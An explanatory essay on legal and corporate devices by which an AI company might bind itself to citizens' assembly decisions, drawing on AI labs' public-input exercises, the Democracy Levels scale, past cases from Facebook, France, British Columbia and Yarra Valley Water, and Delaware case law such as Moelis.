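# Legal and corporate devices by which an AI company could bind itself to public deliberation

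## What it means for a company to be bound by public deliberation

Public deliberation is an organised process in which a broadly representative group of people learns about a question, discusses it and reaches a decision or recommendation. The group is often called a citizens' assembly, and organisers usually choose its members by lottery so that it resembles the population it represents. Governments have used assemblies on subjects such as abortion law and climate policy. In recent years, several companies that build AI systems have tried versions of the method to learn how people want those systems to behave.

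So far the results have been advisory, and the company has been free to ignore them. Under a binding process, the company would have to carry out the assembly's decision unless it was unlawful, technically infeasible or outside the assembly's remit (the written question it must answer and the limits on what it may decide). Creating such an obligation depends more on corporate law, contracts and trusts than on the design of assemblies.

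### What companies have asked the public so far

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran one of the best-known public deliberation exercises in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. In the project, called Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 Americans proposed principles for an AI model and voted on them. Anthropic then trained a research model on the results. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) reports that the public's principles overlapped by roughly half with Anthropic's own, and that the model trained on them showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed no worse on language and reasoning tasks.

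In January 2026 Anthropic published a new, 79-page constitution for Claude, which sets out the values the company trains the model towards. Abiri points out that it doesn't mention the 2023 experiment, and accuses the company of ignoring its own evidence. That accusation goes slightly too far, since *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that one clause from the experiment was used to train a deployed model. Still, one clause is little to take from the advice of a thousand people, and Anthropic had no obligation to take more.

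OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) covered more countries but involved less deliberation. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on matters of opinion, ranked four possible responses to each and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Researchers and software turned the mismatches into proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI reviewed these internally, adopted some, deferred others and set aside the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility.

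OpenAI acknowledged that the study captured individual preferences on particular prompts, with little weighing of one principle against another, and that the researchers never took their final proposals back to the participants. Changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy were also less likely to be adopted, so the public had least influence over the rules that override the others.

Meta's Community Forums come closer to full deliberation. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* covers a forum in which 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed chatbots. The forum used Deliberative Polling, which records people's opinions before and after they discuss a subject. In November 2025, Meta worked with Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere to convene its *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, which asked 503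 people in India and the United States for "considered feedback".

Nothing binding seems to have followed in 2026. Anthropic met scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* says the company hopes these talks "might inform" Claude's constitution. In July, Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026) asked the public for its hardest questions about AI and promised that the company would track and report what it does about them. Anthropic can fully keep this promise to reply without doing anything the public asks. OpenAI classes collective alignment among its "public feedback mechanisms". In October it reorganised the Model Spec around five values, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presented the text as a description of how the company wants its models to behave.

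Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext had already criticised this pattern in a speech written up in *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*. She argued that the labs set the agenda and the public's power "stays advisory". She also wondered whether a process can be real oversight when the organisation it is meant to govern has commissioned it. A binding commitment would not settle that question, but it would remove the most obvious reason for suspicion, which is that the company can ignore the result.

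AI companies have their own reasons to bind themselves to public deliberation. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, and only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI develops and how people use it. This was the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, compared with 43% for independent experts. A company with so little public trust gains little by asking for more, and might do better to make a promise that people can rely on without trusting the company.

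### From advice to obligation: the Democracy Levels

Ovadya and colleagues devised the Democracy Levels, a scale for how much decision-making power a company, government or other authority has handed to a democratic process. They took the idea partly from the levels of automation in self-driving cars, where control passes in steps from the driver to the system. Their running example is a set of rules on persuasion by AI, such as how far a chatbot may go in trying to change a user's political views.

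| Level | What the public process does | The example of rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: the company decides alone | The company writes the rules |
| 1 | Informs the company, which starts the process when it likes and chooses the remit | The process yields recommendations, and the company interprets them and writes the rules |
| 2 | Specifies a complete decision, which stands unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand | The process yields finished rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them |
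| 3 | Makes a binding decision within its remit | The rules take effect as written, unless a process set up in advance finds them infeasible |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically when a stated condition occurs | A process on the rules begins whenever, for instance, the company is about to deploy a new model |
| 5 | Also governs itself, through a system of checks and balances | Public bodies decide what triggers a revision of the rules and how the revision runs |

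By this measure, Collective Constitutional AI and the Community Forums are both at level 1. OpenAI's 2025 exercise, which Ovadya and colleagues do not grade, also fits there. They suggest that Collective Constitutional AI could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had set rules beforehand for merging, rewording, and accepting or rejecting the public's principles. A binding commitment to adopt the result would have raised it to level 3.

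A company at level 2 can no longer reword a recommendation to its liking and call the outcome public input. It must either accept the text as written or reject it by the procedure it laid down. At level 3 the company loses this veto, so the result is no longer just advice.

Level 3 keeps an exception for decisions the company cannot lawfully or technically carry out, and its effect depends heavily on who applies it. If the "pre-established process" for judging feasibility is a meeting of the company's own executives, the company has in effect regained its veto. In 2025, OpenAI's reviewers raised concerns that sound serious, about whether a permissive rule could enable mass manipulation and whether the model could reliably infer what a user intended. OpenAI alone judged whether those concerns were good enough to set a proposal aside. That is unremarkable in an advisory exercise, but in a binding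 one, the choice of who judges would determine whether the company was bound at all.

A company at level 3 also has a simpler way out, because it can keep a promise to obey every assembly by never calling one. At level 4, it commits in advance to a process that covers a fixed domain and begins whenever a stated condition occurs, so it no longer controls when the process starts or how it ends.

The levels apply to kinds of decision, so a company can be at several levels at once. Ovadya and colleagues imagine one that makes release decisions at level 2 and leaves the rules for its models' behaviour to a level 4 process. A company could also accept level 3 for only two years, or until a model passes a particular benchmark, which would limit the damage if the assembly chose badly. But a narrow scope can also weaken a commitment. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* covers the company's mainline,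 general-access models and allows for specialised models that do not fully fit it. If an assembly's decisions bound only that document, they might never affect the specialised models.

A process can reach a high level without being democratic. Meta's Oversight Board operates at level 4 when it reviews the company's decisions about individual posts and at level 1 when it gives broader policy advice, but its membership was not designed to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess a process's quality separately from its level. They warn that moving up the levels with uninformed or unrepresentative participants can leave an authority stuck with a poorly made decision.

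Ovadya and colleagues' list of qualities includes two that are easy to confuse. "Commitment" is whether the authority has undertaken, privately or publicly, to act on the decision. "Ability to bind" is whether it can technically and legally bind itself to the decision. A chief executive can make the commitment quickly, but the ability to bind depends on legal devices. They require this ability but do not specify which devices should provide it.

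### Who can make promises for a company

Anthropic and OpenAI are organised under the law of Delaware, the US state whose corporate law governs most large American companies. A Delaware corporation's stockholders elect a board of directors, which has legal authority over the business. The board appoints officers, such as the chief executive, who run the business from day to day. Directors and officers owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its stockholders. The duty of care requires them, roughly, to inform themselves and decide attentively, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own.

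A company's main internal rules are in its charter and bylaws. The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is the founding document that the company files with the state. The bylaws cover matters such as meetings and elections, and a bylaw that conflicts with the charter is void. To change the charter, the board must ordinarily propose the amendment and holders of a majority of the voting shares must approve it. Stockholders can change the bylaws by themselves, and charters commonly give the board the same power. Policies and published principles rank below both documents, and management can usually rewrite them whenever it wants.

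A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit and whose directors must balance that benefit with stockholders' returns and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic is a PBC, but PBC status alone does not give the public a vote.

A promise to follow an assembly could be made at any of these layers, and its value would depend heavily on which. The Model Spec and Claude's constitution are at the bottom layer. Anthropic calls the constitution the "final authority" on its vision for Claude, but that authority is over the company's other guidance and training. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* classes the constitution as an alignment tool, not as a binding statement of Anthropic's beliefs or a source of legal liability.

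The charter is harder to change, though people do change it. Willison (2026) reviewed copies of Anthropic's certificates that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from Delaware. In 2021 the company's stated benefit was to develop AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later certificates have different wording, and Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives the aim as "the long-term benefit of humanity". The change looks harmless, but it shows that a charter clause lasts only as long as the people with the power to amend it choose to keep it.

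### Why a promise to oneself is weak

Suppose the board of an AI company resolves to adopt whatever an assembly decides about AI persuasion. The assembly votes to forbid a profitable feature. The board meets again and repeals its resolution, quite possibly without breaking any law. The directors may have been sincere the first time, but they kept the power to change their minds, and whoever can make a promise of this kind can usually unmake it. (Earlier corporate promises to follow a public vote have failed in practice.)

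In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a party can gain strength in bargaining by visibly giving up some of its options, because others then have reason to believe what it says it will do. One of his examples is the right to be sued, which textbooks list among the legal privileges of a corporation. This right lets a company make promises that others can rely on. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, because its promises would be worth nothing to the other side.

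In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast found the same logic in English history. The Stuart kings borrowed money and then changed the terms when it suited them, so lenders learned to avoid them. In 1672 Charles II suspended most payments on his debts. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or alter the terms of its loans, and it could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against it. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. North and Weingast argue that the Crown could borrow more because it had become less able to default. Later economic historians, including Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh, have disputed how much the new institutions contributed, since the government's borrowing costs stayed high for decades. Lenders may therefore take a long time to believe even a well-designed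 commitment.

An AI company that wants the public to believe it will obey an assembly is in much the same position as the Crown was. It has power, a record of revising its own rules, and an audience with little reason to take its word. Five questions test whether a commitment deserves belief. A bad enough answer to any one of them can destroy the commitment's credibility, whatever the other answers are. For example, a promise that can't be repealed still deserves little belief if nobody can enforce it.

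1. Who can undo the commitment? Before 1688 the king could do it alone, and afterwards he needed Parliament. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of safety goals it chooses for itself, with a notice that the roadmaps are "subject to change". The company that set the goals can therefore replace them.

2. Who can enforce it? Schelling's right to be sued is useful only if somebody has standing, the legal right to bring the particular claim. In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies signed a White House accord on self-regulation that, as Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, reports, is merely "morally binding". Austin finds the same weakness in the safety standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building. They modelled it on the self-regulator of the US brokerage industry, which has a federal agency supervising it. The AI body has none.

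3. What does a breach cost? Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described advertising in 2024 as a last resort, and in January 2026 the company announced personalised ads. Abiri cites this as evidence that voluntary principles last until they become inconvenient. Strictly speaking Altman had expressed reluctance and promised nothing, so the reversal may have cost OpenAI some goodwill but exposed it to no damages and no loss of control.

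4. Who controls the process? Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, observe that companies choose which questions to open to the public and keep the right to judge whether the answers are feasible. They may, deliberately or not, leave out whatever would most disturb their business. OpenAI picked the prompts that its participants saw in 2025, and a company with that power can obey every answer and still avoid the questions it fears.

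5. Would anyone notice a breach? Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay written with Audrey Tang, takes up a related problem: how rival labs could trust one another to slow down. The answer there is verification plus a witness whom all sides find credible, and evaluators whom a lab has engaged, working to risk thresholds the lab has defined, do not qualify. An assembly would face a version of the same difficulty. A company could print the new persuasion rule word for word in its published guidelines and train the model to do something else.

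## Setting the terms: what past promises to follow a public vote or assembly show

Before a company chooses a legal device to bind itself, it has to write a promise that states what the public will decide, who will take part, when they will decide, and what the company must do afterwards. A social network, two governments and a water utility have made such promises, and the wording strongly influenced how each one turned out.

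### Facebook's user votes

In early 2009 Facebook, now Meta, changed its terms of use, and many users feared it was claiming ownership of what they posted. Facebook (2009) responded by offering them a vote on a new set of governing documents. The result would bind the company if more than 30% of active registered users took part. Under the terms, later policy changes could also go to a vote if they attracted 7,000 comments. The company would still decide when and how to roll out products.

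Facebook held three votes under this rule.

| Vote | Users | Votes needed to bind | Votes cast | Turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 200 million | 60 million | about 600,000 | 0.3% | 74.4% for the new documents | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | 900 million | 270 million | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% for keeping the old documents | Adopted the new ones |
| December 2012 | 1 billion | 300 million | 668,872 | 0.07% | 88% for keeping the old documents | Adopted the new ones and ended voting |

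The first vote caused no trouble, because the users who took part wanted what the company had proposed. But turnout was a hundredth of what the rule required. eWeek's *Facebook Releases Results of Governance Vote* reported that Facebook's general counsel said the company would consider lowering the threshold, but the company never lowered it. In *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* (2012), Facebook's communications chief, Schrage, acknowledged that the process was the same as in 2009, although the number of users had more than quadrupled.

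As Facebook's user base grew, the fixed threshold of 7,000 comments became easier to meet every year, while the threshold of 30% of users became harder, as eWeek's *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies* pointed out. By 2012 a small campaign could force a vote that nobody could realistically win. Privacy activists did so by copying and pasting comments, according to Consumer Watchdog, and Facebook then argued that the system should end because it rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality.

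The documents Facebook proposed to amend contained the voting clause, so in the last vote users were partly deciding whether to keep their right to vote. They chose to keep the old documents by 589,141 to 79,731. Schrage (2012), in *Our Site Governance Vote*, noted that less than 1% of users had taken part despite emails and notices in their news feeds, and that the result was therefore advisory. Facebook had followed its rule exactly, and the new terms took effect that day.

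Nobody established why so few people voted. *Effective Voice* (2020), a study of governance in online communities, lists laziness, ignorance of the vote, low stakes, obscure terms of service and dislike of both options as possible reasons. The threshold of 300 million voters was probably unreachable in any case, since that is nearly the population of the United States.

### France's climate convention

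In April 2019, after months of protests by the *gilets jaunes* (yellow vests), President Emmanuel Macron announced a citizens' convention on climate and said there would be "no filter" on its proposals. Its 150 members, chosen by lottery, spent nine months working out how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". They delivered 149 proposals in June 2020.

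Macron rejected three of them almost at once: a 4% tax on dividends, a change to the preamble of the constitution, and a cut in the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 km/h. Mehr Demokratie's *French climate assembly adopts recommendations* reports that the speed limit proposal had passed the convention with only 60%. Macron promised to pass on the other 146 without filter. The government then divided these between a bill, decrees and the budget, and parliament adopted the resulting climate law in August 2021.

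Many of the convention's proposals were later changed. The convention wanted to make ecocide, the severe destruction of the environment, a crime, but the government made it a lesser offence. Natura Sciences reports that the members gave this version 2.7 out of 10, and that a source in the environment ministry said the government had openly disagreed with them. The change to carbon labels on products was less obvious. In comparing its proposals with the bill, the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat (2021) complained that the government had made labelling conditional on an evaluation of trials, without specifying whether it meant the trials already under way. Such a condition may well be prudent, but it leaves open whether labelling will be introduced at all.

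Estimates of how many of the convention's proposals were implemented differ widely. In spring 2021, European Alternatives, a campaigning organisation, counted 15 as effectively implemented, about a tenth of the total. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) found that the government had implemented 20% of the proposals and a further 51% in modified form. The later study covered four more years of policy, but most of the gap comes from the modified proposals, which can count as successes or failures depending on what the promise meant.

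The promise was also unclear. Berghmans (2024) calls the mandate ambiguous and notes that filters existed in practice, arguably for good reason. "Without filter" could mean that parliament would receive the proposals word for word, or that they would become law. Macron could have guaranteed the first but not the second, because under the French constitution parliament votes on bills. Giraudet (2022), who led the write-up of a research team's observations of the convention, wanted a stronger "commitment structure" to determine what happens to an assembly's proposals.

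The problem is wider than France. CAST's *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025) reports that national climate assemblies seem to have had limited influence on policy, perhaps because their recommendations are hard to fit into policy processes. An AI company's board could promise more than Macron could, because it has no parliament to persuade. But a decision that passes through the company's policy, training and product teams can change at each step.

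### British Columbia's referendum

In the Canadian province of British Columbia, Gordon Campbell's Liberal party made a smaller promise and kept it. Before winning the 2001 election, the party pledged to hold a citizens' assembly on the voting system. The assembly had 161 members: a man and a woman drawn by lot from each of the 79 electoral districts, two Indigenous members and a chair. They had to recommend either keeping the existing system, in which the candidate with the most votes in a district wins its only seat, or adopting another.

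The terms of reference for the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, reproduced in its report *Making Every Vote Count* (2004), allowed members to consider only how votes translate into seats. Any new system had to be compatible with the Canadian constitution, and members had to describe it "clearly and in detail" by 15 December 2004.

British Columbia's legislature passed the *Electoral Reform Referendum Act* in May 2004, while the assembly was still holding public hearings. The Act required any recommendation for change to go to a referendum alongside the general election of May 2005. The result would bind the government if at least 60% of voters approved the proposal and it won a majority in at least 48 of the 79 districts. The government would then have to introduce legislation in time for the 2009 election.

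In October the assembly voted by 146 to 7 for a single transferable vote, a system in which voters rank candidates and each district elects several. Elections BC's *Chief Electoral Officer Announces Results of the Referendum on Electoral Reform* (2005) records that 57.69% of voters supported the change, with majorities in 77 districts. The result easily met the threshold for districts but fell 2.3 percentage points short of the threshold for the overall vote, so the government had no duty to act. Campbell, whom Policy Options describes as unable either to act on the result or to ignore it, announced a second referendum. In 2009 only about 39% voted for the change.

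Several features made the promise easy to keep. The government could hold the promised vote by itself, and the vote coincided with an election that was already due. The legislature had fixed the thresholds before anyone knew what the assembly would recommend, so nobody could tailor them to the proposal. Elections BC, an office independent of the government, ran the referendum and announced the result. Voters across the province would have noticed if the government had cancelled it.

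But Campbell's party never had to keep the hard part of the promise. It had won 77 of the 79 seats under the old system in 2001, and it would have had to introduce a law that made such a victory far less likely. The case is good evidence that a government will keep a precise promise about procedure, but weaker evidence that it will keep one that goes against its own interests.

*An Assessment of the Citizens’ Assembly on Electoral Reform* (Redekop, 2005) reports that about 60% of the 1,603 written submissions favoured a mixed-member system and only 3% favoured the system the assembly chose. Redekop took this as disregard for the public, but it could equally show that people who study a question for months reach different conclusions from people who write in. A company that disliked an assembly's decision could use such a mismatch as an excuse to reject it, so the terms should state beforehand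 that submissions are evidence for the assembly to weigh, not votes.

### Yarra Valley Water's citizens' juries

Yarra Valley Water, a state-owned utility, supplies almost 2 million people in Melbourne. In 2017 it asked a citizens' jury of about 35 customers how to find a balance between price and service that was "fair for everyone". The utility advertised this as handing over "the power to decide".

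The written terms promised less. According to *Price Submission Process 2017* (2017), the design document by newDemocracy, the foundation that oversaw the jury, the chair and managing director would reply within 40 days, in writing and in person. The company would also attach the jury's full, unedited report to the pricing plan it had to submit to the state regulator. None of this, according to the document, compromised the company's ability "to make its own final decision".

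The jury made ten recommendations. Yarra Valley Water fully adopted eight and varied two, according to its *Our Response to the Recommendations* (2017), though it later wrote that it had "accepted all 10 recommendations". The jury had wanted to scrap the A$50 rebate for customers who lose their water for more than four hours, reasoning that people can cope with a short interruption. The company kept the rebate because its own research showed that such interruptions made customers very unhappy, and it absorbed the cost of about A$500,000 a year. It also agreed to spend A$27 million on reducing leaks, but changed how it would charge customers for the work.

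This is a good record for an advisory process. The regulator probably helped, because the company knew that an outsider with power over its prices would read the jury's own words. But under a binding promise, keeping the rebate would have been a breach. Scrapping it was lawful, feasible and within the remit, and the company kept it only because it thought the jury was wrong.

For its 2022 citizens' jury, Yarra Valley Water promised to use the recommendations "to the maximum extent possible" and to explain any it left out (MosaicLab, *Yarra Valley Water Price Submission Citizens’ Jury Panel Process Report*, 2022). That wording still lets the company judge what is possible. The more useful innovation was having customers set the jury's question. Six small customer panels, which included young people and people who were deaf or blind, identified the problems, and their representatives then drafted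 the wording.

### Choosing the terms

An AI company drafting its own promise has eight main choices. The rules on AI persuasion from the Democracy Levels again serve as the example.

**Remit.** A narrow question produces an answer that people can check, as in British Columbia. A broad one lets an assembly address the causes of a problem, but it may also produce 149 proposals and years of argument over which ones count. A narrow question is safer for a first binding process, provided the company has not excluded the commercially important decisions, as Facebook did with product decisions. If the remit covered the wording of rules on persuasion but not the products in which a model persuades people, the company could obey every decision and change very little. Asking an earlier panel to write the question, as Yarra Valley Water did, makes it harder for the company to limit the remit in this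 way.

Scheduling assemblies on a fixed calendar keeps the company from avoiding them altogether, though some may have little to decide. Tying them to events, such as the release of a new model, matches them more closely to need but can lead to disputes over whether an update counts as new. Petitions let the public raise issues the company would rather avoid. They need a threshold that grows with the number of users and a check that each signature comes from a different person, or they will repeat the problems of Facebook's 7,000-comment threshold. A calendar combined with petitions for urgent questions would cover most cases.

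Turnout thresholds are meant to stop a small, motivated group from deciding for everyone, but they also in effect count everyone who doesn't vote as supporting the company's position. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026), a paper on governing shared software, suggests that voting thresholds should depend on a community's size and activity. A company can test a proposed threshold against turnout in earlier votes before adopting it. An assembly chosen by lottery mostly avoids the problem because it needs only a quorum of its own members.

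The majority required within the assembly is a separate question. A simple majority settles more questions, but a narrow win is easy to attack. The 2022 Yarra jury required 80% support and dropped four of its 16 draft recommendations, which gave the remaining 12 more weight but also let a fifth of the jurors block a change. British Columbia's 60% rule defeated a proposal that most voters wanted, and later legislation set the threshold for the province's 2018 referendum at 50% plus one vote. A high threshold is especially suspect when a failed vote leaves the company's own rule in force.

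The terms should specify what form the assembly's output will take. General principles still apply when the technology changes, and ordinary people can write them without learning how engineers train a model, but they leave the company to decide what the principles mean. Averchenkova and colleagues found that the French government responded better to the more detailed recommendations, which suggests asking an assembly for finished rules, perhaps with examples of permitted and forbidden answers. If the company has to redraft the rules for technical reasons, the members should confirm the new text. The terms should also settle whether the company may accept some parts and reject others, because the French government picked among measures that the assembly's members regarded as a package.

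**Deadline.** A promise needs one deadline for the company's reply and another for carrying out the decision. Yarra Valley Water allowed itself 40 days to reply. *South Korea to establish 'Climate Citizens' Assembly' under national climate body* (Lee, 2026) reports that the country's government has proposed giving public agencies three months to answer its climate assembly. A rule on persuasion could take longer to carry out if it requires retraining. A long deadline is better than a vague one, because without a date nobody can tell whether the company is still working on the decision or has abandoned it.

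**Default.** The terms need to say what happens if the company misses the deadline. At Facebook, the company's proposal took effect whenever too few people voted, so low turnout always favoured the company. The opposite default would bring the assembly's text into force automatically. That works for a published rule but less well for a model, because changing a document does not change the model. A stronger default would avoid the need for engineering, for example by keeping the disputed feature switched off until the company complies. A badly drafted decision could then shut down a useful product, which is a reason to include a good exception.

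Macron announced the three refusals after reading the proposals, and a company that can do the same has promised very little. The terms should therefore state from the start the permitted grounds for a feasibility exception. These should include illegality and technical impossibility. A company with no protection against ruinous expense may refuse to sign, but "too expensive" can cover almost anything, so any cost limit should be a stated sum. Disagreement, which was Yarra Valley Water's ground for keeping the rebate, should never qualify. When an exception applies, the company could owe the assembly the nearest feasible version, written reasons and a chance to respond. If the company uses the exception often, or only against costly decisions, that is a sign that the exception is badly drafted or that the wrong person is deciding when it applies.

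**Expiry and review.** A permanent commitment is the most credible, but it could lock in mistakes in a field that changes quickly. A trial of two or three years lets everyone learn from experience, but the company may let the arrangement lapse just as it becomes a real constraint. The British Columbia assembly recommended that the voting system it proposed be reviewed after three elections, with citizens involved in the review. Facebook reviewed its own system alone, concluded that voting had failed, and used the amendment procedure to abolish voting. A company can prevent this by requiring a new assembly's consent before it ends or weakens the arrangement, if the law allows its directors to give away that much control.

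## How far directors may hand decisions to an outside body

Delaware directors can give away a good deal of control over a company, but the law is strict about how. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code (*§ 141. Board of directors*), a corporation's business is "managed by or under the direction of a board of directors" unless the corporation statute or the charter provides otherwise. A charter clause can therefore replace part of the board's authority, but a promise in a contract, bylaw or policy must be compatible with that authority.

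Section 141(a) allows a board to use other people's work. Directors may ask an assembly to draft rules on AI persuasion, just as they ask engineers to design a product, provided they can still reject the draft. They may also sign contracts that narrow their later choices. A company that agrees to buy all its computing power from one supplier can't buy elsewhere until the contract ends, but its directors used their judgment when they signed. A board risks violating Section 141(a) when it agrees in advance to accept somebody else's judgment on a matter that is legally the board's to decide.

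### Where the courts have drawn the line

Every contract limits a board to some degree, and Delaware's courts have spent seventy years deciding how far those limits may go. J. Travis Laster (2024), a judge of the Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, surveyed their decisions in his opinion in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*.

The leading case is *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956). Six stockholders had chosen eight directors, a majority of their company's board, and wanted them to vote as a block. If seven of the eight agreed, all eight would vote that way. If not, an arbitrator would decide. The stockholders would remove any director who disobeyed. The court refused to enforce this arrangement because it took from directors "in a very substantial way their duty to use their own best judgment". The Delaware Supreme Court has since adopted that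 test.

A restriction can fail the test even if it covers only one subject. In *Quickturn* (1998), a company facing a hostile takeover had adopted a defence that a newly elected board could not remove for six months. The Delaware Supreme Court struck down the delay because it restricted the new directors' power over a possible sale of the company. In *Omnicare* (2003), a board had agreed to put a merger to a stockholder vote and had kept no right to withdraw if a better offer came. Two officers with a majority of the votes had promised to support the deal. A better offer came, and the court held, three to two, that the directors could not bind themselves so completely. Many lawyers dislike *Omnicare*, and Laster calls it a "mixed bag".

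The closest precedents for a binding assembly involve boards that let an outsider set the terms of a deal. In *Field v. Carlisle* (1949), a board agreed to buy another company's shares with its own stock and let an appraiser set the exchange ratio within upper and lower limits. The court held the arrangement invalid because the directors had bound the company before seeing the appraisal. Two later courts reached the same result when boards let an outsider fix the price in a merger. A board that promises to adopt whatever an assembly decides also commits itself before seeing the decision. Firm limits on the assembly's remit would not necessarily make that promise valid, since the arrangement in *Field* had limits and was still held invalid.

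There is a good argument for treating an assembly differently. The boards in those cases had given away decisions that the law specifically assigns to directors, such as the price of newly issued stock. No Delaware statute requires directors to decide how far a chatbot may go in changing someone's political views, and in most companies employees settle such questions without the board. The argument weakens as the assembly's powers grow, because an assembly that made the final decision on whether the company may release its main product would be deciding a large part of its strategy.

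Under Delaware law, bylaws may set the process by which a board decides but may not dictate the decision, even if stockholders vote for them. The Delaware Supreme Court held this in *CA v. AFSCME* (2008), which concerned a proposed bylaw that would have made a company repay the campaign costs of stockholders who won board seats. By this reasoning, a bylaw could require an AI company to convene an assembly every year and answer it within 40 days, but could not require the board to obey it.

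The most encouraging case for a company that wants to bind itself is *Grimes v. Donald* (1996). A chief executive's contract allowed him to leave with up to $20 million if the board unreasonably interfered with his management. A stockholder argued that the directors had in effect surrendered control to him. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that a board does not give up its authority merely by making a business decision that limits its later choices. The directors could still overrule the chief executive if they were willing to have the company pay him under the contract.

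An AI company could use the same structure by promising a large payment whenever it departs from an assembly's decision. But the payment cannot be so large that no board would trigger it. In *Politan v. Masimo* (2023), a chief executive stood to collect as much as $1 billion if a third of the board changed, and the court allowed a challenge to the arrangement to proceed. The permissible sum depends partly on the company's wealth, so a large AI company might lawfully promise a payment that a start-up could not.

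### The Moelis case

Ken Moelis took his investment bank public in April 2014. The day before its shares began trading, the company signed an agreement that gave him control over most of what its board could do. The directors needed his written approval in 18 areas, including borrowing more than $20 million, adopting a budget, appointing senior officers and changing the company's name. He could also choose a majority of the directors. His share of the votes later fell from 96.8% to about 40%, but the approval rights remained. In March 2023 a pension fund that owned shares in the company sued.

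The company argued that no court could separate these restrictions from those in ordinary contracts, since a bank loan may also stop a board from paying dividends. In February 2024 Laster rejected this argument and held most of the challenged terms invalid. He found that the earlier decisions implied a two-step test. A court first asks whether a term belongs to the company's internal governance or to an external commercial deal, then applies the *Abercrombie* test if the term belongs to internal governance. Laster found no case in which a court had used section 141(a) to strike down a term in a purely commercial agreement.

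He listed seven features that help distinguish the two, though none is decisive. The table shows how they apply to a contract in which an AI company promises an independent non-profit that it will adopt an assembly's rules on persuasion.

| Feature | In a governance arrangement | In the contract with the non-profit |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Often a specific section of the corporation statute | The general power to make contracts |
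| Other party | A director, officer or stockholder | An outsider |
| Subject | How insiders may authorise the company to act | Who approves a rule for the company's products |
| Commercial exchange | Hard to find | Hard to find, unless the non-profit supplies money or services |
| Role of the control rights | They are the purpose of the agreement | They are the purpose of the agreement |
| Usual remedy | A court order | A court order, since damages would not give the public its rule |
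| Duration | Long, and hard for the company to end | Long, and hard for the company to end |

Only the first two rows clearly favour the company. The last two pose a problem because a promise is more credible if the company can't end it and a court will order performance, but both features make the contract look more like governance. A short, cancellable contract with only modest damages for breach would avoid the problem, but few people would have reason to rely on it.

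Laster added that Moelis could have obtained nearly all the same rights lawfully through the charter, or by taking a single special share whose terms would have become part of the charter. In *Seavitt v. N-Able, Inc*, Laster (2024) held that a charter must state such terms itself and cannot adopt them by referring to a private agreement, because the parties to that agreement could then change the charter without a stockholder vote.

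Many companies had agreements like Moelis's, and the Delaware General Assembly acted within five months. Its *DE SB313* (2024) created section 122(18), which lets companies make such agreements with stockholders despite section 141(a). The law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2024) explains that the provision sits in the statute's list of corporate powers to make clear that companies have the authority to sign them. The section took effect on 1 August 2024 and covered existing contracts, but not lawsuits already under way, so the Moelis case continued under the old law.

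On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's ruling. It distinguished void acts, which have no legal effect and can never be made valid, from voidable acts, which stand until a court annuls them. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, by Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, explains that the company could lawfully have put the founder's rights in its charter, so putting them in a contract made them voidable at most. A defendant can defeat a challenge to a voidable act by showing that the plaintiff waited unreasonably long, and the pension fund had waited nine years. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) stresses that the court did not decide whether the terms were valid.

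Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) predicts that stockholders will find it harder to challenge a term as invalid in all circumstances. In May the Delaware Supreme Court ended a similar case, *BRP Group, Inc. v. Wagner* (2026), in which the stockholder had sued more than three years after the company went public. According to *Stockholders Agreement Challenge Ends Like Moelis* (2026), she conceded that her general challenge was too late but argued that she could still contest particular uses of the agreement. She still lost, but a stockholder might try the same argument whenever an AI company's board followed an expensive decision by the outside body.

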